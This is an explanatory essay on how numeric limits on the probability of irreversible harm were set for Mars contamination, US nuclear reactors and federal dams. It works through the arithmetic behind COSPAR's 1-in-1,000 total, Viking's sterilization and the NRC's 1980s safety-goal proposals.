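# How Numeric Limits on the Probability of Irreversible Harm Have Been Chosen

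## What a numeric risk threshold states

A risk threshold is the probability of a specified harm, over a specified period or number of activities, above which somebody has to act. Regulators have set such numbers for nuclear power, dams, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions, where they cannot safely find the right level of caution by trial and error. More recently, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would regard severe risks from their AI models as intolerable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

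Three other thresholds have longer histories. In 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, agreed to limit the probability that Earth organisms would contaminate a planet "during the period of biological exploration" to 1 in 1,000, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for core damage, an accident that severely damages a reactor's fuel, according to the agency's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States, uses 1 in 10,000 per year as its basic guideline for the failure of any one dam in its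 *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022).

Mars has the strictest of the three limits by a wide margin when each is expressed as a chance for the whole enterprise, even though its stated number is the laxest by a factor of ten. Explaining this difference requires specifying five things about each number: the harm, the unit of exposure, the period, whose risk is counted, and what happens when an estimate exceeds the limit.

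| | Mars | US reactors | Reclamation dams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm | Earth microbes reproduce on the planet | Severe damage to the reactor's fuel | Uncontrolled release of the reservoir |
| Unit of exposure | All missions of all nations together | One reactor | One dam facility |
| Period | The whole period of exploration | One year of operation | One year |
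| Whose risk | No person's: the search for life on Mars | People near the plant, indirectly | People living below the dam |
| If an estimate is too high | Designers must sterilize further or make a crash less likely | Nothing automatic: regulators weigh it when they judge their rules | A stronger case to reduce the risk or study it |

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a report by Britain's workplace and industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides any risk into three components: the probability, the event, and how bad the consequences are. The reactor and dam numbers specify a probability and an event, but not how bad the consequences are. A reactor's fuel can melt inside a sound containment building without hurting anyone outside, and a dam can fail above an empty valley. Core damage is a proxy measure, which engineers use in place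 of the harm itself because it is easier to calculate.

Koessler and colleagues offer a template for an AI threshold, under which a system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do economic damage of size X. The template leaves X and Y blank and gives no time period. Because it limits an increase in risk, applying it requires estimating the chance of that damage with and without the system and subtracting one from the other.

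Comparing limits in different units can be just as misleading. US aviation rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite for contrast, allow a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, this equals 3 in a million per aircraft-year, about 33 times stricter than the reactor benchmark. Without the conversion, the aviation limit would look 100,000 times stricter.

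A yearly figure is also an average. The NRC (1998) noted in a letter on its safety goals that risk can be substantially higher for short periods, such as when operators have partly drained a reactor's cooling loops. Suppose a reactor runs at a yearly rate of 1 in 20,000 for fifty weeks and at 1 in 1,000 for the other two. Its average is about 1 in 11,600, which is below the benchmark, even though it ran at ten times the benchmark for two weeks. The period for Mars was hard to define because nobody knew how long the exploration would last. Some planners counted it in missions and others in years, such as the twenty from 1968 to 1988.

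### From one reactor to a whole programme

The conversion between a per-unit number and a whole-programme number takes two lines. If each unit has a yearly probability p of an accident, and there are n units running for t years, then

expected accidents = p × n × t

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If 100 reactors each ran for 40 years at exactly the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected number of core-damage accidents over those 4,000 reactor-years would be 0.4. The chance of at least one somewhere in the fleet would be 1 − 0.9999^4000, or about 33 percent, even though core damage at any given plant would be very unlikely.

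The second line assumes that accidents are independent and that p is known. If all the reactors share an undiscovered flaw, accidents will tend to cluster. The expected number can stay at 0.4 while the chance of having none and the chance of having several both rise.

The same calculation for 360 dams, each exactly at the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline, gives about one failure every 28 years and a 76 percent chance of at least one in 40 years. Many of the dams have lower estimates, so this is a ceiling rather than a forecast. *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) reports that the agency examined the limit against its whole inventory and was comfortable with the overall risk if every dam stayed below 1 in 10,000.

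COSPAR's limit of 1 in 1,000 covers every mission by every nation. To hold 100 reactors over 40 years to the same overall chance, each would need a core damage frequency of about 1 in 4 million per reactor-year, 400 times lower than the benchmark. The two harms have little in common, so this difference does not make the nuclear number wrong. But a per-unit threshold does little to limit the overall chance of harm unless someone also specifies how many units there will be.

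Some early proposals for US reactors based per-reactor numbers on the projected size of the whole nuclear programme. In a proposal described in the NRC history, General Atomics associated a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year with the programme's total projected lifetime. It put events with an even chance of happening in that time into its highest-frequency class. By the formula above, an even chance at that frequency implies a programme of roughly 7,000 reactor-years. A per-reactor number chosen this way needs revisiting if the industry grows well past the projection.

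### Limits, goals and whose risk counts

A numeric risk threshold can be a limit or a goal. An operator must not exceed a limit, but exceeding a goal does not by itself forbid the activity. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that advises the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposed pairs of limits and goals. For delayed cancer deaths from accidents, the limit was 10 per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output from a large reactor, and the goal was 2. A plant with an estimate of 5 could therefore run, but its owner would still have to look for improvements worth their cost.

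Neither of the 1 in 10,000 figures is a limit in this sense. The Commission wrote in 1990 that objectives of this kind "are not to be imposed as requirements themselves". The Bureau of Reclamation avoids even the terms "criteria" and "tolerable risk", because different teams produce its estimates by different methods, often with a good deal of expert judgement. In Reclamation's words, an estimate above the line gives "increasing justification to reduce or better understand the risks", and a dam may stay above the line if engineers can make a well-founded case for leaving it alone. By contrast, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, calls for action on an intolerable risk almost irrespective of cost.

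A threshold can limit individual risk or societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills a particular person or an average one. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Societal risk takes into account how likely accidents are and how many people each would kill. Two dams that are equally likely to fail can pose the same individual risk to each resident, but the societal risk is higher if the dam threatens a town rather than a farmhouse.

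Reclamation covers both individual and societal risk with one chart. It uses a dam's annual failure probability as the measure of individual risk. This overstates the risk to most residents, because floods from failed dams have typically killed a few percent of the people in their path. For societal risk, the agency multiplies the failure probability by the expected deaths to get the annualized life loss, and sets the guideline at 0.001 deaths a year. If a failure would kill 10 people or fewer, the basic guideline of a 1 in 10,000 failure probability applies. A dam whose failure would kill 100 people has to meet a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

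HSE instead uses an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A chemical site might have three possible accidents: a fire that kills 5 people, once in 1,000 years; an explosion that kills 60, once in 10,000 years; and a toxic cloud that kills 300, once in 100,000 years. Only the last two kill 50 or more people, so the frequency at N = 50 is their sum, about 1 in 9,100 a year. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year, so the site passes at that point on the curve. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

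Even when a risk is within the limit, British law requires operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. (The US nuclear version is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable".) HSE distinguishes between a tolerable risk, which people live with for some benefit while expecting others to keep reducing it, and an acceptable one, which they take more or less as it is. For members of the public, the tolerable region runs from a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year down to 1 in a million. Suppose a new valve would prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year for twenty years, or 0.2 deaths in all. At HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million per death prevented, the benefit is £200,000. An operator cannot refuse the valve merely because it costs £250,000, since regulators can excuse only costs grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

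Comparing a risk with a numeric threshold requires a single estimate, but analysts usually have a range. Suppose they think it 90 percent likely that a dam's failure probability is 1 in 100,000 a year, and 10 percent likely that they have missed a flaw that makes it 1 in 1,000. If the guideline is 1 in 10,000 a year, their most likely value is a tenth of that. Their mean, 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109, is slightly above the guideline, and their 95th percentile, 0.001, is ten times the guideline. The same evidence can therefore put the dam on either side of the guideline, depending on which figure is used. The NRC chose means for its safety goals in 1986, while Reclamation asks for best estimates with ranges around them, so even two identical thresholds may set different standards.

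### What irreversibility changes

A harm is irreversible when nobody can undo it or fully compensate those who suffer it. Irreversibility complicates the kind of trade-off in the valve example, which puts a price on small reductions in risk spread over many people. HSE says its £1 million figure is neither the value of a real person's life nor the compensation due for losing it.

Irreversibility also rules out the usual way of correcting a bad threshold, which is to wait for failures and count them. Reclamation could compare its guideline with its own record of one failure in about 10,300 dam-years up to 1976, when Teton Dam in Idaho failed. It could do this because it had several hundred dams and the country survived the loss of one. If a spacecraft contaminates Mars, COSPAR will learn that its estimates were probably too low, but it will have no similar planet on which to use better ones.

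HSE treats irreversible consequences as a reason for more stringent measures, increasingly so as uncertainty grows. It gives no formula for how much more stringent they should be, and much depends on who or what cannot recover.

The reactor and dam thresholds are mostly about death, which is irreversible for those killed. But the people who remain can hold an inquiry and tighten the rules.

The nuclear thresholds barely cover permanent losses to a region that involve no deaths. In 1980 the Advisory Committee discussed the loss of an important aquifer or rich farmland but proposed no goal for either, because nobody had yet developed a sound rationale for a limit. An NRC staff group later recommended that the goals count only the economic value of such losses, because anything beyond that was hard to quantify. The Commission's final policy of 1986 set two objectives, both defined only in terms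 of deaths, so a plant could meet them and still have an appreciable chance of making a district uninhabitable.

Contaminating Mars would harm a field of science. If microbes from Earth spread there before anyone has settled whether Mars has life of its own, researchers may never get a clear answer. COSPAR's limit is therefore temporary. In 1964 the committee asked for protection until the search for life "can have been satisfactorily carried out". After that, by this reasoning, contamination would matter much less.

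None of the three thresholds covers harm that is irreversible for humanity, and they are poorly suited to it. If a hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it is also 1 in 10,000, which is exactly HSE's individual limit for the public. Over a century, that is about a 1 percent chance of extinction. Individual risk does not reflect how many people the hazard would kill at once.

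The Bureau of Reclamation's rule for larger death tolls depends on the number killed. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would require a probability of about 1 in 8 trillion a year, and that counts only people now alive. The Bureau stops at 1 in a million, which the rule reaches at 1,000 deaths, because it considers further spending on a single dam uneconomic beyond that point. HSE notes that there is no generally agreed weight for the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly. It also accepts that society may refuse some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme, and no probability would serve as a threshold for those.

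## How the Mars contamination limit was divided among missions

In December 1957, less than three months after the launch of Sputnik, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg sent the president of the US National Academy of Sciences a memorandum headed "Lunar Biology?". By February the Academy had passed a resolution urging scientists to plan their first flights so that they would not permanently ruin later experiments. CETEX, an international committee on contamination, met in 1958 and 1959 and advised space agencies to sterilize spacecraft bound for other planets. According to the National Research Council, CETEX thought Mars had to stay clean only until people could travel there and study it. COSPAR took over the subject on CETEX's advice.

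NASA's first standard was complete sterilization. In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, who ran its space flight programmes, ordered staff to sterilize any payload that might hit a celestial body, which taken strictly meant killing or removing every microbe. According to *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a history of NASA's planetary protection work, the agency gave this up because treatment harsh enough to kill everything could also wreck the equipment, and even hospital sterilization leaves some living material. Once NASA accepted that a microbe might survive, someone had to decide how small the chance should be.

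In 1962, L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory based a limit on what was technically achievable. He estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a surviving microbe to 1 in 10,000 per landing, and a NASA conference adopted that as its goal. He then adjusted the figure for the chance that Earth microbes would find somewhere to grow on each planet. For Venus, he put that chance at 1 in 1,000. He divided 1 in 10,000 by this and concluded that a mission could have a 1 in 10 chance of releasing live organisms there. For Mars, he assumed that growth was nearly certain, so the limit stayed at 1 in 10,000.

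### Sagan and Coleman's derivation

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman instead asked how clean each spacecraft must be for scientists to finish a whole programme of experiments before anybody contaminates Mars. Their article appeared in May 1965, and a slightly revised version, *Decontamination standards for Martian exploration programs*, followed in 1966. The inputs to their calculation also appear in *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, a paper written under a NASA contract after a meeting in December 1965.

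| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Mars stays clean until the experiments are done | 0.999 | Choice |
| Successful experiments wanted | 1,200 | Choice |
| Share of the risk given to landers | One half | Choice |
| Flybys and orbiters | 30 | Forecast |
| Experiments per lander | 20 | Forecast |
| Chance that a lander works after touchdown | 0.9 | Engineering judgement |
| Chance that an experiment works and suits conditions on Mars | 0.1 | Guess |
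| Chance that a released organism grows and spreads | 0.01 | Judgement, with some laboratory evidence on survival |

A 0.999 chance of staying clean leaves a tolerated total of 1 in 1,000. Half of it, 0.0005, goes to the landers and half to the flybys and orbiters. The rest is division:

successful landings needed = 1,200 ÷ (20 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 667

tolerated chance of contamination per landing = 0.0005 ÷ 667 ≈ 0.00000075

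organisms released per landing = 0.00000075 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 0.000075

tolerated chance of impact per flyby or orbiter = 0.0005 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.000017

The third line means that, on average, fewer than one lander in 10,000 may release a live organism. The last line has no growth factor because Sagan and Coleman assumed that an unsterilized spacecraft would contaminate Mars if it crashed there. They printed limits of about 2 in 10,000 for landers and 4 in 100,000 for impacts, both more than twice the values here. According to the critique, most of the difference arose because they used logarithms to the wrong base.

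The number of missions is a bigger problem. Sagan and Coleman wrote of 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments. Sixty landers with 20 experiments each would complete 1,200 only if every experiment succeeded. At the success rates Sagan and Coleman used, the landers would complete 108. The formula therefore divides the landers' half of the risk among the 667 landings needed to complete 1,200 experiments, though nobody was planning that many. Dividing it among 60 would have let each lander release about 8 organisms per 10,000 landings, eleven times as many as the formula allowed.

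Almost none of the values in the table came from measurement. No spacecraft had yet operated on the surface of Mars, and in *Contamination of Mars*, Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) admitted they were "very ignorant of the relevant parameters". They described 0.999 as the measure of a "commitment" and noted that the original article had invited readers to put in their own values.

A COSPAR study group met in Florence in May 1964 and worked from Sagan and Coleman's analysis, which had not yet been published. Each member gave a best estimate for every parameter, and the group continued until it settled on 1 in 10,000. COSPAR then adopted two limits. The chance of a single viable organism aboard a lander had to be less than 1 in 10,000, and the chance that an unsterilized flyby or orbiter would accidentally hit Mars could be at most 3 in 100,000, over about a decade. COSPAR counted organisms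 aboard the lander, which is stricter than counting those released onto the surface, as Sagan and Coleman had done. It did this partly because its advisers did not know how many organisms would escape from a lander over the decades.

The lander limit equals the one Jaffe had proposed two years earlier as the best that engineers could do. The match provides little confirmation, because the inputs were so uncertain that a different guess about growth alone could have changed the answer tenfold.

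The same number also allowed different risks of contaminating Mars, depending on how likely growth was assumed to be. It allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance per landing if growth was nearly certain, as Jaffe assumed, but a 1 in a million chance under Sagan and Coleman's growth estimate.

### The shared total of 1 in 1,000

The 1964 limits applied to single spacecraft and were based on an assumed total risk of 1 in 1,000. In May 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee recommended making the total itself the rule, and NASA wrote it into a policy directive on 6 September 1967. COSPAR as a whole adopted it in 1969, when its Decision No. 16 replaced the interim limits of 1964, according to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018). The international rule lasted until 1984, when COSPAR switched to categories of mission. Lawrence Hall, NASA's planetary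 quarantine officer, dates the rule to 1964 (Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*), but the total was only an assumption then.

COSPAR divided the total among countries. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other nations together received 1.2 in 10,000. NASA's quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions, based on each mission's type and how many similar missions the agency expected to fly.

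According to Hall's records, Mariner 3 and 4 had allocations of 4.5 in 100,000 each, Mariner 6 and 7 had 3 in 100,000 each, and Mariner 8 and 9 had 7.1 in 100,000 each. The total was 2.9 in 10,000, about two-thirds of the American share. After the flights, a contractor estimated that the six missions had run a combined risk of only 3.9 in 100,000, less than a seventh of their allocation. Nearly all of it came from Mariner 9, which went into orbit around Mars. The flybys had run almost no risk, and Mariner 8 never reached Earth orbit. NASA could therefore allocate more to the next project. It had first given the two Viking missions 7.2 in 100,000 each, or 1.44 in 10,000 together, and it raised the combined figure to 2 in 10,000.

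The allocations and the post-flight estimates were based on calculated risks. Nobody had inspected Mars for microbes, and a wrong assumption about microbial growth or survival would have affected both.

### The contamination equation

To show that a mission kept within its allocation, engineers multiplied six factors. In the National Research Council's notation:

Pc = N₀ × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

- **N₀, initial bioburden.** This is the number of organisms aboard before sterilization. Technicians swabbed exposed surfaces and cultured what they collected. They could not swab the inside of a solid part, so laboratories ground up, fractured or dissolved samples, and NASA settled on an average of 130 spores per cubic centimetre of non-metallic material.
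- **R, reduction by sterilization.** This is the fraction of organisms that survive treatment. A reduction of four orders of magnitude makes R equal to 1 in 10,000.
- **PS, survival in flight.** The Jet Propulsion Laboratory exposed microbes to the vacuum and temperatures of space for up to 180 days and found no dramatic or consistent killing. Ultraviolet light is far deadlier, but dust or an outer layer of other microbes can block it.
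- **PI, impact.** For a lander this is close to 1. Controllers kept it low for other spacecraft by aiming them to miss Mars by a wide margin and correcting the course in steps, so that one lost on the way would fly past.
- **PR, release.** Boeing put microbes into pellets of spacecraft material, then smashed some at high speed and sandblasted others to imitate crashes and wind erosion.
- **Pg, growth.** This is the chance that a live organism, once on the planet, multiplies there. Researchers grew microbes in simulated Martian conditions, but the results were inconclusive because nobody knew how much water the real ones would find.

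Hall's version of the equation adds up such products for every source of microbes on the spacecraft, from the lander's surfaces to the gas in its thrusters. In either version, the result approximates a probability only when it is small, and with enough spores it can exceed 1.

### Viking's allocation and heat treatment

Each of the two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, was allocated a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the planet. NASA divided this allocation among three routes: large pieces of the spacecraft hitting Mars by accident, particles knocked off its surfaces, and organisms on the lander itself. NASA put the probability of growth on Mars at 1 in a million. A review committee's best estimate had been 3 in a billion, but it had also allowed a small chance that the true value exceeded 1 in 10,000.

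Before the final sterilization, the lander carried 300,000 spores. If all of them survived the flight and escaped, NASA's growth value of 1 in a million would give 300,000 × 0.000001 = 0.3 for an unheated lander, which is 3,000 times the allocation. The National Research Council says that heating reduced the number of spores by four orders of magnitude, which leaves 30 spores and a result of 3 in 100,000, within the allocation. With the committee's best estimate of growth, the result for an unheated lander would be 9 in 10,000. A modest allowance for spores that never escape might then have brought it within the allocation without heating. But NASA used 1 in a million, which, according to the National Academies, required heat sterilization of the entire lander but not of the orbiter.

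The calculation treats every spore as a separate trial, which may be badly wrong. A growth value of 1 in a million could mean that Mars has a few habitable spots and that one spore in a million reaches one. Then 300,000 spores together have a chance of roughly 0.3. But it could also mean that there is only a 1 in a million chance that any Earth microbe could grow anywhere on Mars. In that case the spores all fail or succeed together, and the chance of contamination stays near 1 in a million however many land. Hall's definition of growth combines both kinds of doubt, so the figure of 0.3 could be about right or 300,000 times too high.

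In June 1975, staff at the Kennedy Space Center sealed each lander in a protective shell and circulated hot nitrogen through it. The specification required 30 hours at 111.7°C, counted from when the coldest contaminated point reached that temperature. Including warming and cooling, one lander spent more than 43 hours in the chamber and the other almost 50.

Engineers describe such a treatment by its D-value, the time it takes to cut a population of spores to a tenth of its size. Hall gives D-values at 125°C of half an hour for spores on exposed surfaces, one hour for those between joined surfaces, and five hours for those buried inside materials. Each 21°C drop in temperature multiplies these values by ten. At 111.7°C, 30 hours should therefore achieve about fourteen tenfold reductions on exposed surfaces, seven between joined ones, and fewer than two inside materials. Manufacturers had already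 heated many components separately, which helped with the buried spores. The credited reduction of four orders of magnitude is far below the fourteen calculated for exposed surfaces. Hall gives a reason for caution, warning that a hardy remnant might survive however long the heating lasted.

The initial number of microbes was also uncertain. Estimates for a Viking-type capsule ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion, according to Meltzer, and the highest estimate called for over 20 more hours of heating than the lowest.

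The Viking mission cost about $1 billion. Sterilization accounted for over 10 percent of that, according to Dirk Schulze-Makuch and Alberto Fairén, two scientists who consider such sterilization a waste of money, as reported in Big Think's *How Sterile Do Mars Spacecraft Really Have To Be?*. Sterilization also limited the experiments. The heat would have broken down glucose, so the biologists could not offer this common nutrient to any Martian microbes, and they dropped an experiment that needed an enzyme. A chemical analyser on one lander developed a leak during the final heating. NASA did not repair it, because opening the shell would have meant sterilizing the lander again and perhaps missing the launch window.

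The limit of 1 in 1,000 was only part of the reason for this. Viking also carried instruments to look for life, and a single microbe from Earth could have led to a false discovery. The biology team set its own limit of 1 in a million on the probability of contaminating its experiments, and the manufacturer baked the team's instrument for 54 hours at 120°C before it was installed.

### Disputes over the total and the shares

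Most critics in the 1960s disputed the inputs rather than the total. Horowitz, Sharp and Davies (1967), in *Planetary Contamination I*, argued that Mars was more hostile than scientists had supposed, so the rules should be eased. They thought that microbes sealed inside a spacecraft would almost never get out, so cleaning the surfaces would be enough. Sagan and colleagues replied that a crash could pulverize a lander and that the relevant probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more. A microbe that divided only once a month could, if nothing else limited its growth, fill the Martian soil in less than a decade. Sagan and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to relax the standard.

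That reply defends caution, but it does not explain why the total should be 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Sagan and colleagues allowed for an uncertainty of "say, a factor of 100" in the commitment. Steg and Cornell's *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* came closer to a method for choosing the number. Their model counted both the data scientists would lose through contamination and the data they would lose when missions failed to collect any. On that basis, they suggested that the requirements might be too strict. Counting both losses is a merit of the approach, although only the loss from contamination is irreversible.

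The Soviet share caused a different argument. In 1967, Bruce Murray and two colleagues argued that the United States could relax its own standards considerably, because the Soviet probe Zond 2 might have hit Mars and the West could not evaluate how Soviet engineers sterilized their spacecraft. They proposed matching the American contribution to some fraction of the microbes that Soviet missions had probably delivered. Sagan and colleagues compared this to throwing lighted matches into a dry forest because a companion had already thrown one. The first match might not start a fire, so throwing more would still add to the risk. If the chance that Mars was already contaminated were 5 percent, for example, the expected benefit of American sterilization would fall by only 5 percent.

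Under a fixed total, if one country uses more than its share, the others must use less to keep the sum at 1 in 1,000, which is the opposite of what Murray proposed. COSPAR could not enforce this or even keep complete accounts. It urged launching nations to report the estimated risk of each mission, but Hall acknowledged that full international cooperation "has not yet been attained". NASA could check its own estimates against the American share, but compliance with the worldwide total depended largely on trust.

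The shares depended on a forecast of how many missions would fly. *Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards* calculated that COSPAR's 1964 limits made sense only for a programme of about 555 lander launches and 17 flybys and orbiters. It gave 30 of each as a more reasonable forecast for the decade. With those numbers, the allowed probability of an organism being aboard a lander could rise to about 2 in 1,000, while the allowed probability of an accidental impact by a flyby or orbiter would have to fall slightly, to about 2 in 100,000.

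An error of this size affects heat sterilization less than it seems to. Loosening the lander limit 17-fold shortens the heating by only about 1.2 D-values, because each D-value kills nine-tenths of the remaining spores. The critique gives the extreme example of a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil. It would hold about 2 trillion spores, and 15 D-values of heating would still bring it within the critique's revised limit. The critique therefore doubts that counting the microbes on a real spacecraft is worth the trouble.

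Overestimating the number of flights wastes effort, but it leaves risk that NASA can allocate later, as it did for Viking. Underestimating the number is harder to correct because NASA cannot recover the risk already used by spacecraft on Mars. NASA later extended the period of biological interest from 20 years to 50, so the same total risk would have to cover two and a half times as many missions if launches continued at the same rate.

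## How US nuclear safety goals were set by comparison with everyday risks

COSPAR's planners divided a total allowed risk for the whole exploration of Mars among missions. American nuclear regulators instead considered a single reactor and compared its dangers with those that people living nearby already faced.

For two decades, US regulators had used no number. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress that public safety depended on reducing the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but gave no figure. Its staff judged reactors by the deterministic approach, described in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). Regulators prescribe a list of accidents, and the applicant must show, on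 cautious assumptions, that the plant would keep temperatures, pressures and radiation doses within limits in each one. This method assesses consequences rigorously but likelihood only roughly, and it ignores accidents that are not on the list.

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested setting the limit as a line on a graph. One axis shows how much radioactive iodine-131 an accident would release, and the other shows how often such an accident may happen. Each possible accident is a point that must fall below the line, so larger releases must be rarer. The amount of iodine is a proxy for harm, which also depends on the wind and on who lives nearby. Because the line applies to each accident separately, an analyst can split one accident into ten variants, each a tenth as frequent, and bring all ten below the line without making the reactor any safer. An F–N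 curve prevents this by adding the frequencies together.

The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff proposed a single number in 1973, while studying what would happen if a reactor's emergency shutdown failed during a routine disturbance. They suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. By "serious" they meant an accident that led to doses above those in the siting rules, which were 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and several hundred rem to the whole body at once can kill.)

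Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, answering questions from Congress, proposed the same limit of once in a million reactor-years but applied it to a much worse accident. It defined a serious accident as one with consequences like those of the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, which might kill a hundred people. The comparison helped Congress picture how bad the accident would be, but it did not explain why once in a million reactor-years was rare enough.

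### Three Mile Island and the demand for a stated goal

On 28 March 1979, a loss of cooling destroyed much of the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radioactivity reached the public, but the accident exposed a gap in the NRC's policy. The agency had licensed the plant on a finding of no "undue risk" without ever saying how much risk remained.

Seven weeks later the Advisory Committee recommended that the NRC consider numerical goals. It conceded that engineering judgement would often remain the main or only basis for decisions, but thought that numbers would provide a yardstick for it. The president's commission on the accident and the NRC's own inquiry group urged the agency to explain its safety objectives better. According to the NRC history, the agency replied that it was ready to issue an explicit policy on safety philosophy and on trading safety against cost.

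The NRC included the task of setting safety goals in its 1980 action plan. According to the agency's *Task V.A*, the plan called for numerical goals only to the extent that the issues "reasonably lent themselves" to them. It also called for standards for reviewing past decisions in light of new rules. This was pressing because dozens of plants had been licensed under older requirements, and with each new rule the agency had to decide which of them needed to be altered.

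By June 1982, Solomon and Nelson (1982), at the research organization RAND, had assessed about 90 safety criteria and goals. Four sets of proposals from 1980 and 1981 contained similar numbers, though people had arrived at them in different ways.

### The proposals of 1980 and 1981

| Proposal | Core damage, per reactor-year | Risk to one person | Risk to the population | Main yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
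| Advisory Committee | Goal of 1 in 10,000 | Well below all other risks combined, at any age | Delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours: limit 10, goal 2 | Coal power and everyday risks |
| Atomic Industrial Forum | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts | Ordinary death rates |
| Chauncey Starr | No number | Upper bound 1 in 10,000 a year, with a far lower design target | No number | Routine living and natural hazards |
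| General Atomics | No separate number | A dose of 5 rem at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 100 or 0.1 delayed cancer deaths at 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Expected life of the US nuclear programme |

The Advisory Committee's proposal was the only one formally presented to the Commission, the small group of appointees who head the NRC. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, and it set its limit for delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power at the bottom of that range, 10. Its figures for early deaths, which follow soon after a large radiation dose, were one-fifth as high, with a limit of 2 and a goal of 0.4.

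The committee's goal for melted fuel, 1 in 10,000, seems to reflect roughly the lowest frequency that analysts could credibly support, rather than how much core damage the public would accept. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, because of sabotage, earthquakes and failures of several systems at once. It therefore put a separate limit on the chance that melted fuel would lead to a large release.

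The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. For early deaths, it raised the death toll N to a power slightly above one:

equivalent deaths = N^1.2

Ten accidents that kill 10 people each count as about 158 equivalent deaths, while one accident that kills 100 counts as 251. This weighting affected how much a plant owner should spend on safety, because the committee proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent one equivalent early death and $1 million to prevent one delayed cancer death. Removing a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 100 people at once would justify spending about $126,000 a year, compared with $50,000 if every death counted equally. The committee wanted to give designers an incentive to avoid catastrophes, but it could not determine from the comparison with coal how strong that incentive should be. With an exponent of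 1.5, the same accident would have counted as 1,000 equivalent deaths instead of 251.

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted the added risk to the most exposed person to be an insignificant part of that person's yearly risk of dying, which it took to mean 1 in 100,000 a year. Its limit for the whole population was at least ten times stricter than the Advisory Committee's goal. It was less demanding on spending, and valued a reduction in dose at $100 per person-rem, a tenth of the figure then used in radiation protection. One person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The Forum equated its $100 figure with $1 million per life saved, which it considered comparable to the cost of other safety measures. It asked for a three-year trial and did not want the numbers to become licence conditions for individual plants.

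Starr, who worked at the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, thought that owners already had a strong motive for safety, because an accident much too small to hurt anyone outside could still destroy an expensive plant. On this view, regulators should concentrate on what protects the public but not the plant, such as remote sites and containment buildings, and check that owners follow their own financial interest. Three Mile Island gives this view some support, since the owner's loss was enormous and the public's exposure was small, but the prospect of such a loss had not prevented the accident.

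Starr set the upper bound for the public at a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per person per year, similar to the risks of ordinary life. The design target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. The NRC history gives this target inconsistently, as 1 in 100 million and as 0.1 deaths per million (1 in 10 million), so it was either 10,000 or 1,000 times lower than the upper bound. Starr intended this gap to allow for errors in the risk estimates, so that a plant designed to the target would probably stay below the bound even if the estimates were badly wrong.

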